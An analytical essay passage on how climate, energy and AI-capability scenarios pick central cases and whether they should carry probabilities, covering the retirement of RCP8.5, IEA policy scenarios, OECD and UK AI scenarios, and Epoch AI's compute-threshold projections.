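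The word "become" also started an argument about whether RCP8.5 had ever been plausible. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) describes the change as "real progress in global climate action". The University of Melbourne's *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* likewise treats the retirement as a sign that the world has avoided the worst case. In AEI's *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, Pielke objects to the suggestion that policy made RCP8.5 implausible. He argues that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had shown that its coal use was unrealistic from the beginning.

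Even the scientists behind the new scenarios described RCP8.5's past likelihood differently. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that it has "never been a likely outcome". Chris Smith, another author of the 2026 paper, told them that it "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 but that the world has since made it implausible. These statements are compatible because the paper counts a scenario as plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible. If a scenario's likelihood fell from 5% in 2010 to 0.1% now (both figures hypothetical), it would have been unlikely all along but implausible only recently.

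Hausfather and colleagues tried to separate real progress from the correction of a mistaken baseline. The new medium scenario has 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7°C less than the 4.5°C in RCP8.5. But the average no-policy scenario in the IPCC's database has about 3.5°C, which they consider a much more justifiable starting point. Measured from there, policy and technology have reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C. The remaining 1.0°C is the difference between RCP8.5 and the average no-policy scenario, so it comes from correcting the baseline.

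The choice of baseline affects estimates of avoided damage even more than estimates of avoided warming. If damage rose with the square of warming, a common simplification, reducing warming from 4.5°C to 2.8°C would appear to prevent 2.8 times as much damage as reducing it from 3.5°C to 2.8°C. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline would help both an official who wanted to praise past climate policy and an advocate who wanted to show how much more could be gained.

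The figure of 0.7°C is uncertain. Hausfather and colleagues say that nobody can know what would have happened without these changes. They add that the database is from 2022, so some of its no-policy scenarios already include cheaper clean energy, which makes the estimate of progress slightly too low. If Pielke and Ritchie are right that no-policy scenarios generally contain too much coal, the estimate is too high. Climate Action Tracker, which uses another method to estimate warming under current policies, shows a somewhat larger drop, from 3.6°C in its 2015 projection to 2.6°C in its 2026 one.

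The final scenarios may also change the estimate of progress. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke 2026) reports that the July version of the medium scenario has 2,528 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels up to 2100, down from 3,098 billion in the April version. It still puts the scenario's warming at about 3.0°C, which would reduce the estimate of progress to 0.5°C. Estimates between 0.5°C and 1.0°C all seem defensible, and all are well below 1.7°C.

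Pielke adds that the new range for current and pledged policies, about 4.1 to 5.7 W/m², is lower than what RCP4.5 was once supposed to achieve through aggressive policy. Most of that range is actually above 4.5. Still, current policies and pledges might now deliver outcomes close to those that studies once presented as a success of climate policy.

### Judging a scenario as a forecast

On 16 May 2026, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections, meaning RCP8.5, were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC made no such admission. The IPCC neither created nor retired RCP8.5. Researchers working under the World Climate Research Programme, a separate body, design the shared scenarios.

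Trump's post also treats a conditional statement as a forecast. RCP8.5 described a world with no climate policy and rapidly growing use of coal, and scientists used climate models to calculate how much that world would warm. The condition turned out to be false, but the scenario's retirement provides no evidence that the calculation was wrong. To show that, a critic would have to run the models with the greenhouse gas concentrations that actually occurred and compare the results with observed warming.

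The Trump administration had been more accurate in an executive order of May 2025. It called RCP8.5 a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions and accused federal agencies of using it misleadingly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against climate regulation, similarly acknowledges in *RCP8.5* (2026) that nobody designed the scenario as a reference case. It blames the "legions of experts" who presented it as plausible or even likely.

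Newspapers spun the retirement much as Trump had. Spratt (2026) lists headlines including "Climate doomsday scenarios just got a major rewrite", in *The Australian*, and "The climate apocalypse? Don't count on it", in *The Washington Post*. Readers who knew RCP8.5 only as business as usual had good reason to think a prediction had failed. Hausfather conceded to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often interpreted the scenario that way.

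## Naming scenarios by their assumptions, and the dispute over probabilities

The climate scenarios that Van Vuuren and colleagues published in 2026 have names such as High, Medium and Low, which refer to emissions. Earlier names like RCP8.5 gave only the forcing in 2100, and readers had to work out what kind of future that meant. All seven new scenarios include some climate policy, so none is an obvious candidate for the label "business as usual".

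### Seven scenarios and their markers

The teams behind the scenarios released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, written for the climate website Carbon Brief, Hausfather (2026) ran the data through a simple climate model with 841 different settings. The last column of the table gives the median warming and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

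| Scenario | Emissions | Model that produced the marker run | Total CO₂ from 2024 to 2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with governments rolling back climate policy | GCAM | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then falling to net zero CO₂ by 2100 | WITCH | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Climate policies frozen as of 2025 | IMAGE | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
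| Medium-to-Low | As in Medium until 2040, then falling to net zero CO₂ by 2100 | COFFEE | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Low enough that warming probably stays below 2°C | MESSAGE | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts than in Very Low, then net removal of greenhouse gases | AIM | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Low enough to return to 1.5°C with as little overshoot as plausible | REMIND | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

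Naming the scenarios by their warming in 2100 would have made High-to-Low and Medium look almost identical, at 2.8°C and 2.9°C. But in High-to-Low the world has stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air by then, while in Medium it still emits 34 billion tonnes a year and warming passes 3°C around 2110. An engineer designing a bridge to last until 2130 would need to know which scenario applied.

The names do not specify what kind of society produces the emissions. Modelling teams trying to reach high emissions got similar results from a world of hostile, protectionist blocs and from a rich world that runs on fossil fuels. Van Vuuren and colleagues preferred the hostile blocs for High because adapting to climate change would be harder there, and used the rich world for High-to-Low because it could plausibly afford to change course. They call such storylines illustrative and expect other researchers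 to combine the same emissions with different storylines, so High is not a prediction of trade wars.

Each marker run comes from a different model, which limits what researchers can learn by comparing them. IMAGE and MESSAGE would probably give somewhat different emissions even for identical policies, so subtracting Low from Medium does not isolate the effect of policy. Comparisons of RCP8.5 with RCP4.5 had the same problem, but researchers may now be able to use the modelling teams' alternative versions to compare two scenarios from the same model.

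Without a no-policy scenario, the set cannot show how much past climate policy has achieved, only what governments would gain by doing more than they do now or lose by doing less. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that High is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the others. Some of the criticism of RCP8.5's plausibility also applies to High, because it assumes the world burns considerably more fossil fuel than the known reserves that companies could extract at current prices. Van Vuuren and colleagues defend it on the grounds that total resources, including undiscovered and currently uneconomical deposits, are larger still.

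### Medium is not the middle

The Medium scenario has the second-highest warming and total emissions of the seven. Three scenarios explore the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, so many of the lines are near the bottom of the chart. The fourth-warmest scenario, in the middle of the ranking, is Medium-to-Low, at 2.3°C. Medium is called that only because it belongs to the middle group, between two high scenarios and three low ones.

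Van Vuuren and colleagues offer Medium as a benchmark, not as the most likely future. The range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C shows how much the climate might warm if emissions followed this exact path, but leaves out the uncertainty about whether governments will keep their policies frozen for 75 years.

They expect people to find High and Very Low less likely than the five scenarios in between, because they put those two at the edges of what they consider plausible. They leave any more precise judgement to other researchers, so a reader cannot tell from this which of the five is most likely.

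### What "current policy" leaves open

"Current policy" can refer to enacted law, official pledges or recent trends, even though it sounds more precise than "business as usual". Suppose a country gets 34% of its electricity from renewable sources in 2025, and that share has been rising by three percentage points a year. The law requires 40% by 2030, and the government has pledged 70% by 2035. A modeller could project a share for 2035 of 40% (the law), 70% (the pledge) or 64% (the trend). Even the law alone doesn't determine the projection, because it sets only a minimum, which cheap solar panels might lead the country to exceed.

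Studies that use the label get different results. Hausfather reviewed about five years of studies in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*. Their central estimates of warming by 2100 under current policies had a median of 2.7°C, and most were between 2.3°C and 3°C. Including uncertainties in emissions and in the climate's response widened the range to 1.9–3.7°C. He calls current policy "something of a moving target", since a 2021 study describes different laws from a 2024 one. The Medium scenario's 2.9°C is towards the high end of the central estimates.

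Hausfather thinks warming could end up above or below the current-policy estimate. After two decades in which climate policy has mostly become stricter and clean technology has developed faster than expected, he thinks emissions below the current-policy path are considerably more likely than frozen policies. But when other researchers surveyed IPCC authors, 58% gave at least a 50% chance that warming would reach 3°C by 2100. Each of those respondents therefore has a median forecast of 3°C or more, which is above the typical current-policy estimate, whereas Hausfather expects a departure in the other direction.

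The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes two scenarios that interpret existing policy differently, the Current Policies Scenario and the Stated Policies Scenario. Its *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains the difference. The table compares both scenarios with Medium.

| | Medium | Current Policies (IEA) | Stated Policies (IEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
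| Enacted laws and measures | Included | Included | Included |
| Plans that are not yet law | Left out | Left out | Included as far as the IEA finds them achievable |
| After a policy's end date | Same level of effort | Same level of effort | Effort continues to increase |
| New technology | Can keep developing | Spreads more slowly than in recent years | Spreads faster than in Current Policies |

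Japan's standards for cars, for example, aim to reduce the fuel use of new cars from 5 litres per 100 km in 2016 to about 4 litres in 2030, and both IEA scenarios include this. After 2030, fuel use stays at 4 litres in Current Policies, which assumes that the government will set no new targets, and falls to about 3 litres by 2050 in Stated Policies, which assumes that it will keep setting them. The law covers only the years up to 2030, so neither figure is more faithful to it.

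Current Policies, in the bottom row of the table, assumes slow progress on obstacles such as weak electricity grids and lack of finance, so its results depend partly on pessimism about technology as well as on policy. The IEA warns that it would be misleading to call this scenario "business as usual". New energy technologies are already spreading quickly, and business as usual would mean that they continue to do so, or even speed up.

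The IEA dropped its Current Policies scenario in 2020 and brought it back in 2025. It says the scenario is worth looking at again because the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed are over. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, claims that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, forced the agency to change direction. Both explanations could be true, and neither makes the scenario more or less likely.

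The outlook for oil depends heavily on the scenario. In Current Policies, demand does not fall before 2050, according to New Energy World's *IEA scenarios see no oil demand peak before 2050* (2025). In the same Outlook, fossil fuel use peaks before 2030 if governments carry out their stated policies. Carbon Brief's *IEA* describes Current Policies as a world in which governments abandon their plans. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, had complained that the previous year's Outlook lacked a forecast of the world continuing on its actual path. It titled its response to the 2025 edition *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*.

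Both descriptions are exaggerated. A bill can fail by getting stuck in parliament, without the government abandoning it. And a scenario in which new technology spreads more slowly than in recent years is not simply a continuation of the actual path. The IEA says that none of its scenarios is a forecast, but the think tank calls them forecasts.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 had no best guess and no probabilities. In 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that readers would then assign their own probabilities. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs some idea of how likely each scenario is. If the people who know the scenarios best don't estimate this, the decision will depend on the guesses of people who know less.

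Such guesses can go badly wrong with the new climate set. Three of its seven scenarios have median warming below 2°C because climate scientists want to study different ways of meeting the Paris goals, not because those futures are especially likely. A reader with no further information might naturally treat all seven as equally likely and put the chance of staying below 2°C at three in seven, or about 43%. If the designers had added two more high scenarios, the same reader's answer would have fallen to 33%.

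Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature* later that year. They argued that nobody can give objective odds for human choices. Physicists can estimate odds by repeating an experiment and counting the results, but nobody can repeat the 21st century, and its emissions depend on decisions people have not yet made.

This is true, but it does not rule out subjective probabilities. People give odds for elections, which also depend on human choices and happen only once, and over many elections it becomes clear whose odds were good. Forecasts of emissions in 2100 are harder to check, because today's forecasters will not live to see the results. Still, a careful guess by experts would be better than assuming that all scenarios are equally likely.

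A more serious difficulty is that the people who use the odds can also change them. Suppose a parliament is about to vote on a ban on coal power, and asks an adviser how likely it is that coal power will end by 2040. The adviser says 70%, which includes a 60% chance that the ban will pass. Some members then vote against the ban because coal seems to be on its way out anyway, and the ban fails. The adviser's figure helped to make itself wrong. It would have been more useful to say that the chance is 90% with the ban and 40% without it. (These give the same overall figure, since 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.)

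Probabilities conditional on the user's own decision avoid this problem, and they answer much of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection as well as Schneider's. They are harder to produce for a global set of scenarios, because its users include nearly every government in the world, and each government's decisions are outside events for the others.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities. They acknowledge that probabilistic studies can be valuable, but say that these require methods and subjective judgements that "are not widely shared across the community". The dispute over RCP8.5 supports this claim, since published estimates of its likelihood ranged from less than 5% to 35%. But a planner would want to know about such wide disagreement, which van Vuuren and colleagues could have reported as a range.

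Some readers have already filled the gap, as Schneider predicted. In July 2026, three months after the scenarios came out, Pielke suggested treating the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium, which he put at 2.3°C to 3.0°C of warming, as "the equivalent of a baseline or reference range". His choice was reasonable because this range covers most other projections of current policies and national pledges. He also stressed that High is not a reference scenario, but expected some people to use it as one anyway.

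The range works better as an informal forecast than as a baseline for measuring the effects of policy. In Medium-to-Low, governments start to strengthen their policies after 2040. A study that used this scenario as its baseline would underestimate the benefit of new climate policy, because the baseline already includes some new policy.

### Probabilistic emissions projections

The rival approach is to produce a probability distribution for emissions directly. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite three recent attempts. Rennert and colleagues combined statistical projections of population and economic growth with experts' judgements about emissions. Moore and colleagues simulated how public opinion, policy, technology and the climate affect one another, and ran their model many thousands of times. Liu and Raftery fitted a statistical model to each country's past emissions and economic growth.

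Liu and Raftery (2021) estimated a 5% chance of staying below 2°C of warming if current trends continued, and a 26% chance if every country met its 2030 pledges and then kept cutting emissions at the same rate. Both figures are far below the 43% that someone would get by counting scenarios. Each figure also depends on an assumption about policy, just as a scenario does, so anyone making a probabilistic projection still has to decide what "current" means.

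Averaging over possible futures requires weights. Estimating the social cost of carbon is an example. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of harm in a low-emissions future, $100 in a medium one and $300 in a high one. With equal weights, the average is $150. With weights of 30%, 60% and 10%, it is $105. If the scenarios come without weights, a government agency that has to publish a single number will have to supply them.

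Statistical models are also limited because they are fitted to past data. A model fitted to emissions from before solar power became cheap would give too little probability to a rapid decline, and its narrow interval would make the forecast look more certain than it should. Scenarios are better at making people consider a break with the past. A planner could reasonably take the odds from a probabilistic projection and use scenarios to examine futures that the projection might have missed.

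### AI scenarios without probabilities

Government bodies that write AI scenarios have mostly followed Grübler and Nakicenovic. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The paper's four scenarios are named for the pace of AI progress: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. They range from a plateau near 2025 levels to AI that matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks.

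The paper names no central case, and it assigns no probabilities because its authors consider the future of AI too uncertain. They conclude that the evidence is not strong enough to rule out any of the four scenarios. But they also interviewed nine experts, mostly in computer science and robotics, about the performance they expected in 2030. The answers fit Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although the experts found a much wider range plausible. Readers can take these answers as a best guess, but they come from very few people, and the paper does not report how many leaned towards each scenario.

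One of the paper's illustrations was out of date by the time the paper appeared. For Progress Stalls, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that AI systems would level off at double their 2025 time horizons. In software engineering, this meant that AI in mid-2030 would complete tasks that take a human expert four hours, with a 50% success rate. By February 2026, when the paper was published, METR's estimate for the best model was already about 12 hours. Hobbs and colleagues call their figures indicative, and AI could still stall in other areas, such as robotics or learning from experience. But in software, the future they considered plausible for 2030 was no longer possible unless AI systems lost existing abilities. Even when a scenario is only a few months old, its numbers are worth checking against recent data.

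The British government published a similar set in June 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, has five scenarios on three trajectories for AI's capabilities:

- Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", and AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks.
- Progress continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks.
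- Progress speeds up in "Take-Off", and AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The report excludes estimates of likelihood from its scope and also has no central case. Counting scenarios would again be misleading, because the resulting shares of 40% for slow progress, 40% for continued progress and 20% for take-off only reflect how its authors divided up the possibilities. For the original version, they took five major uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and removed all but 13 as incoherent. Experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative, and choosing for diversity favours unusual futures over likely ones.

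The Government Office for Science also says that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each. This overlap is a stronger reason to leave out probabilities than uncertainty alone. If two scenarios can both partly come true, their probabilities do not have to add up to 100%, and it is unclear what would count as one of them happening. The OECD's four scenarios have a related problem, because the OECD says they do not cover every plausible future.

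The British scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. This deals with the difficulty in the coal example, at least for British users, because officials could ask how probable each trajectory is if the UK does nothing new, and the answer would not depend on what they decide.

Both documents still contain forecasts. The British report lists among its key findings that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", and none of its scenarios has progress stopping, whereas one of the OECD paper's scenarios does. Choosing which futures to include is a judgement about likelihood, and the two groups of authors chose differently despite having access to much the same evidence.

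The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to be a "shared baseline" for planning across government, and Hobbs and colleagues say something similar. Both use "baseline" to mean the whole set of scenarios, which could confuse readers who know the word from climate research. A department that chose one scenario as its baseline and planned only for that would be doing the opposite of what they intended.

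### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute takes Schneider's side. It describes three levels that AI might reach by 2030 and asks people to give numbers for how well each will fit. In the version that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarizes, even the slow scenario has AI that can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete five-day coding tasks and run research laboratories semi-autonomously. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms all human software engineers and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

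The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the average probabilities that economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public gave to each scenario being the closest match to the world in 2030. The institute surveyed these groups between October 2025 and February 2026.

| Group | Slow | Moderate or rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 39% | 61% (47% moderate, 14% rapid) |
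| 52 AI experts | 38% | 62% |
| 38 superforecasters | 45% | 55% |
| 401 members of the public | 41% | 59% |

The institute does not name a central case, but readers can infer one from the probabilities. For economists, the moderate scenario is the most likely of the three. It also contains the median, because slow and rapid each have less than half of the probability. Together, though, the other two are slightly more likely than moderate. For superforecasters, the median is also in the moderate scenario, but only just, because slow has 45%. If they gave rapid progress more than 10%, moderate would have less than 45%, and slow would be their most likely scenario.

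A person who expects AI to stall completely has to choose the slow scenario as the closest match, since nothing slower is available. The 39% therefore covers everything from no further progress to the fairly capable AI that the slow scenario describes, and the probability of that description alone must be lower. Grouping futures by their closest match does avoid the overlap between the British scenarios, because exactly one of the three scenarios can be closest to any given future, so the probabilities add up to 100%.

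*Introducing LEAP*, which announced the results of an earlier survey by the institute, left out this qualification. In the 2025 survey, the institute asked its panel of AI experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, but the announcement reported the first figure as a 28% chance of slow progress. A commenter pointed out that it should at least have been described as the chance that slow progress would match reality best, and reported that the institute had agreed to correct this. A later version of the summary, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), gives the figures as shares of panelists.

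The share of votes a scenario is expected to get is different from the probability that it will win the vote. Suppose one expert is sure that 2030 will be hard to classify, so that 23% of the panel will choose rapid and most of the others moderate. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first expert thinks rapid has no chance of winning. The average answer can still be read as the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will pick rapid, but that isn't the probability most readers would have in mind.

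Once the scenarios have probabilities, researchers can combine them with other forecasts. The institute asked economists to predict annual economic growth by 2050, and their median forecasts were 2.5% overall and 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, growth in the other two scenarios has to average about 2.3% for the figures to be consistent (0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.3 ≈ 2.5). This check is rough because it treats medians as means. But it suggests that economists expect nearly normal growth even in the moderate scenario, which some readers will find hard to believe because that scenario includes semi-autonomous laboratories.

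## Central scenarios in forecasts of AI compute

Forecasters of AI compute usually name a central case, even when they give it no probability. Epoch AI's 2025 projection of how many models will exceed compute thresholds documents nearly every step in arriving at one. Its three scenarios are called "conservative", "median" and "aggressive". The result matters to regulators because a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that applies to a handful of models today might apply to hundreds by 2030, and they would then need either more staff or a higher threshold.

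### How Epoch AI built its median scenario

The projection counts a model only if it is "notable" (for example, highly cited or record-setting on some test) and Epoch AI can estimate its training compute. Versions that share one large training run count once, so DeepSeek-R1, which its developer made by training DeepSeek-V3 further, doesn't add to the total.

The calculation starts with the largest training run of each year, whose size depends on spending, computation per dollar and duration. At the start of 2025, a leading cluster cost about $3 billion. At $34,000 per chip, including servers and networking, $3 billion would buy about 88,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip can perform 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 35% of that, a 100-day run comes to almost 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These values are near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. The result is close to Epoch AI's estimate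 of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3.

The researchers then distributed compute among the year's other models following the pattern from 2010 to 2024, when a few models used nearly as much compute as the largest run and many used far less. They drew the expected number of models from this distribution and counted those above the threshold.

The scenarios differ in three inputs. The table shows their values in 2030 and the resulting number of models.

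| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

According to Epoch AI, the median scenario "simply extrapolates historical trends". In this scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold each year, while the number of new notable models grows by 18% and the number of models near the largest run by 11%.

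Epoch AI's median scenario assumes that the number of notable models grows exponentially, although a straight line fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better. Epoch AI chose exponential growth because this fits better from 2000 onwards and because AI publications have also grown exponentially. It used the straight line for the conservative scenario. With linear growth, the median scenario would have had 68 new models in 2030 instead of 162. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to delays in reporting.

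The researchers then checked how much electricity all the projected training runs would need. The draft scenarios needed too much, so they lowered the projected cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario, and by half to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. The revised median scenario needs about 50 GW for training, half of the roughly 100 GW they expected all AI to use worldwide in 2030. The aggressive scenario needs about 700 GW, which they consider plausible but unlikely.

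After this correction, the median scenario assumes slower growth than a pure extrapolation would give. Epoch AI estimates that investment in the largest cluster has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, $3 billion at the start of 2025 would become $729 billion by the start of 2030. Reaching $200 billion by then requires investment to grow only 2.3-fold a year. If computation per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year and the length of runs 1.13-fold, as the study assumes, training compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year (2.3 × 1.3 × 1.13) rather than 4.6-fold. The power check explains only part of this gap, because the draft figure of $300 billion was also well below the trend.

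The gap probably has little effect on the figure of 235, since by 2030 the largest runs will be far above 10²⁶ FLOP in every scenario. It matters more at higher thresholds. The first model above 10²⁸ FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one.

The 13 staff forecasts of spending in 2028 were another check, as were the same people's estimates of how many models would be near the largest run in 2027. The scenarios roughly match the average answers, but this is weak evidence because the forecasters worked for the organisation that compiled the trends and, according to the study's acknowledgements, their forecasts helped calibrate the scenarios. For the aggressive scenario, the researchers chose the number of models near the largest run mainly to agree with an earlier staff forecast.

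### A median with conditions

The figure of 235 is a median only if the three main inputs follow the paths in the table. The researchers fixed those paths, then drew random values for computation per dollar, the length of runs and the distribution of compute across models. The projection also leaves out wars, natural disasters and the effect of regulation on developers.

Turning this into an overall median would require estimating how likely the inputs are to end up above or below those paths. Epoch AI calls the outer scenarios "plausible extremes" and gives them no probabilities. But it says the model is designed for the scenarios its researchers "believe are most likely", so a reader could reasonably take 235 as a forecast.

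The chart shows an 80% band for each scenario. According to the captions, the bands cover only the inputs that do not vary between scenarios. They exclude uncertainty about investment, which differs by a factor of 33 between the conservative and aggressive scenarios in 2030. Uncertainty about chips and the length of runs spans only a factor of 3 to 10.

Suppose, for example, that each band runs from two-thirds to one and a half times the scenario's count, which gives 157 to 353 for the median scenario. Suppose also that the median scenario has a 50% probability and the other two have 25% each. The overall 80% interval is then about 56 to 570. The count has a 57% chance of falling outside the median scenario's band, so a regulator who took that band for the full range would probably be wrong.

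The overall median also depends on the scenarios' probabilities. With these probabilities, it stays at about 235, but it would fall to about 180 if the conservative scenario had a 40% chance and the aggressive one 10%.

Another forecast from the same spring was somewhat lower. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a 90% interval of 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. The interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 82, whereas Epoch AI's median scenario has 80 models about a year earlier, by the beginning of 2028.

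### Thirty models by the start of 2027

Epoch AI's median scenario has 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027. The conservative scenario has about 10 by then and the aggressive one about 80.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which dates from about mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate "speculative". Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. The list is too old to confirm or rule out a projection for January 2027, but it shows how quickly the count would have to rise to meet one.

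The largest known run has grown more slowly than the trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI's overview of its findings listed Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3 onwards, it would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around August 2025 and 5 × 10²⁷ by September 2026. The actual shortfall may be less than tenfold, because the overview may be out of date and developers often keep their training compute secret.

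Secrecy also affects the projection. If developers disclose less, Epoch AI could count fewer than 30 models even if 50 had passed the threshold. A regulator who can demand the figures from developers would count all 50.

The largest runs might have stopped growing for a while for practical reasons. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year and needed them to run its products and experiments. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. Developers had also found that they could improve existing models more cheaply by training them further to reason. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer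 that he did not expect a 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run until 2027. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) has an open forecasting question on whether any training run will reach that level before June 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Extrapolating that total would therefore have given a fairly accurate forecast for 2025, while extrapolating the size of the company's largest pretraining run would have given an overestimate.

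### What other central cases assume

The thousandfold increase in training compute by 2030 comes from a later Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI recommends trend extrapolation as the "baseline" for compute in that report, but also uses the word for the least that AI will be able to do by 2030. A reader could therefore mistake the expected path of compute for a lower limit, or the lower limit on abilities for what Epoch AI expects.

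McKinsey's *The cost of compute* has three scenarios for investment in AI data centres up to 2030. In the lowest, companies add 78 GW of capacity and spend $3.7 trillion. In the middle one they add 125 GW and spend $5.2 trillion, and in the highest 205 GW and $7.9 trillion. McKinsey uses the middle scenario throughout the article without giving it a probability. Efficiency gains hardly reduce demand in this analysis, because McKinsey expects developers to use the savings for more experiments and training.

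The "$7 trillion" in McKinsey's subtitle is the middle scenario's $5.2 trillion plus $1.5 trillion for data centres that do other work, rounded up from $6.7 trillion. If the other work costs the same in every scenario, the totals run from $5.2 trillion to $9.4 trillion. The $5.2 trillion could then be either the middle estimate for AI alone or the low estimate for all data centres, so it is ambiguous unless whoever quotes it says which.

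McKinsey also modelled compute demand in the United Kingdom for the government, and the British science and technology ministry published the results in an annex to its Compute Roadmap (DSIT, 2025). The annex measures demand by the power that computing equipment needs, which was 1.8 GW in 2024. Its executive summary says that demand could grow to "as much as 13.6GW by 2035 in a high-demand scenario". The body of the annex also has a "main scenario" that reaches 9.6 GW and a low scenario that reaches 7.4 GW. The summary is accurate, but someone who reads only the summary will remember a 7.5-fold increase instead of the main scenario's 5.3-fold increase.

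The summary also warns of a possible 5 GW gap between British supply and demand in 2030, based on high demand of 8.5 GW and supply of 3.3 GW. According to the annex's methods section, McKinsey expects "medium" demand of 6.3 GW and "base" supply, which would make the gap 3 GW.

Even the meaning of "base" is unclear. The chart of the medium supply scenario adds up to 5.3 GW in 2030, not 3.3 GW. With medium supply and medium demand, the gap would be 1 GW. The 3.3 GW probably comes from the low supply scenario, in which planning delays and slow grid connections persist and supply reaches 5.4 GW by 2035. "Base" would then mean what happens if the government does nothing, not the middle of the range. This would be a sensible comparison case because the annex argues for government intervention, but readers need to know that the estimated gap depends on this choice.

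DSIT cautions that the projections are preliminary, largely depend on existing trends continuing, and are not an agreed government forecast. It is less careful with a global figure for electricity use. The annex first says that AI data centres "could" use more electricity in 2030 than Japan uses now, then that they "are expected to" use more than 945 terawatt-hours, without naming a scenario for either statement.

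Europe 2031 (2026), a story in which Europe loses control of its future because it neglects AI, uses "default" very differently. Modelled on AI 2027, it describes its storyline as "not meant to be a prediction" but plausible enough to take very seriously. Its accompanying *Compute Forecast* reads more like a prediction. It estimates that AI data centres worldwide will grow from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. In the "default scenario", just under 70% of this capacity is in the United States, about 15% in China and slightly more than 5% in Europe.

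In this scenario, the authors assume that the ambition of European policy stays constant and that developers will build most of the data centres they have announced in Europe. In the alternative, which the story's epilogue hints at, Europe aims for a 15% share. Total capacity is the same in both scenarios because the authors think chip factories limit it.

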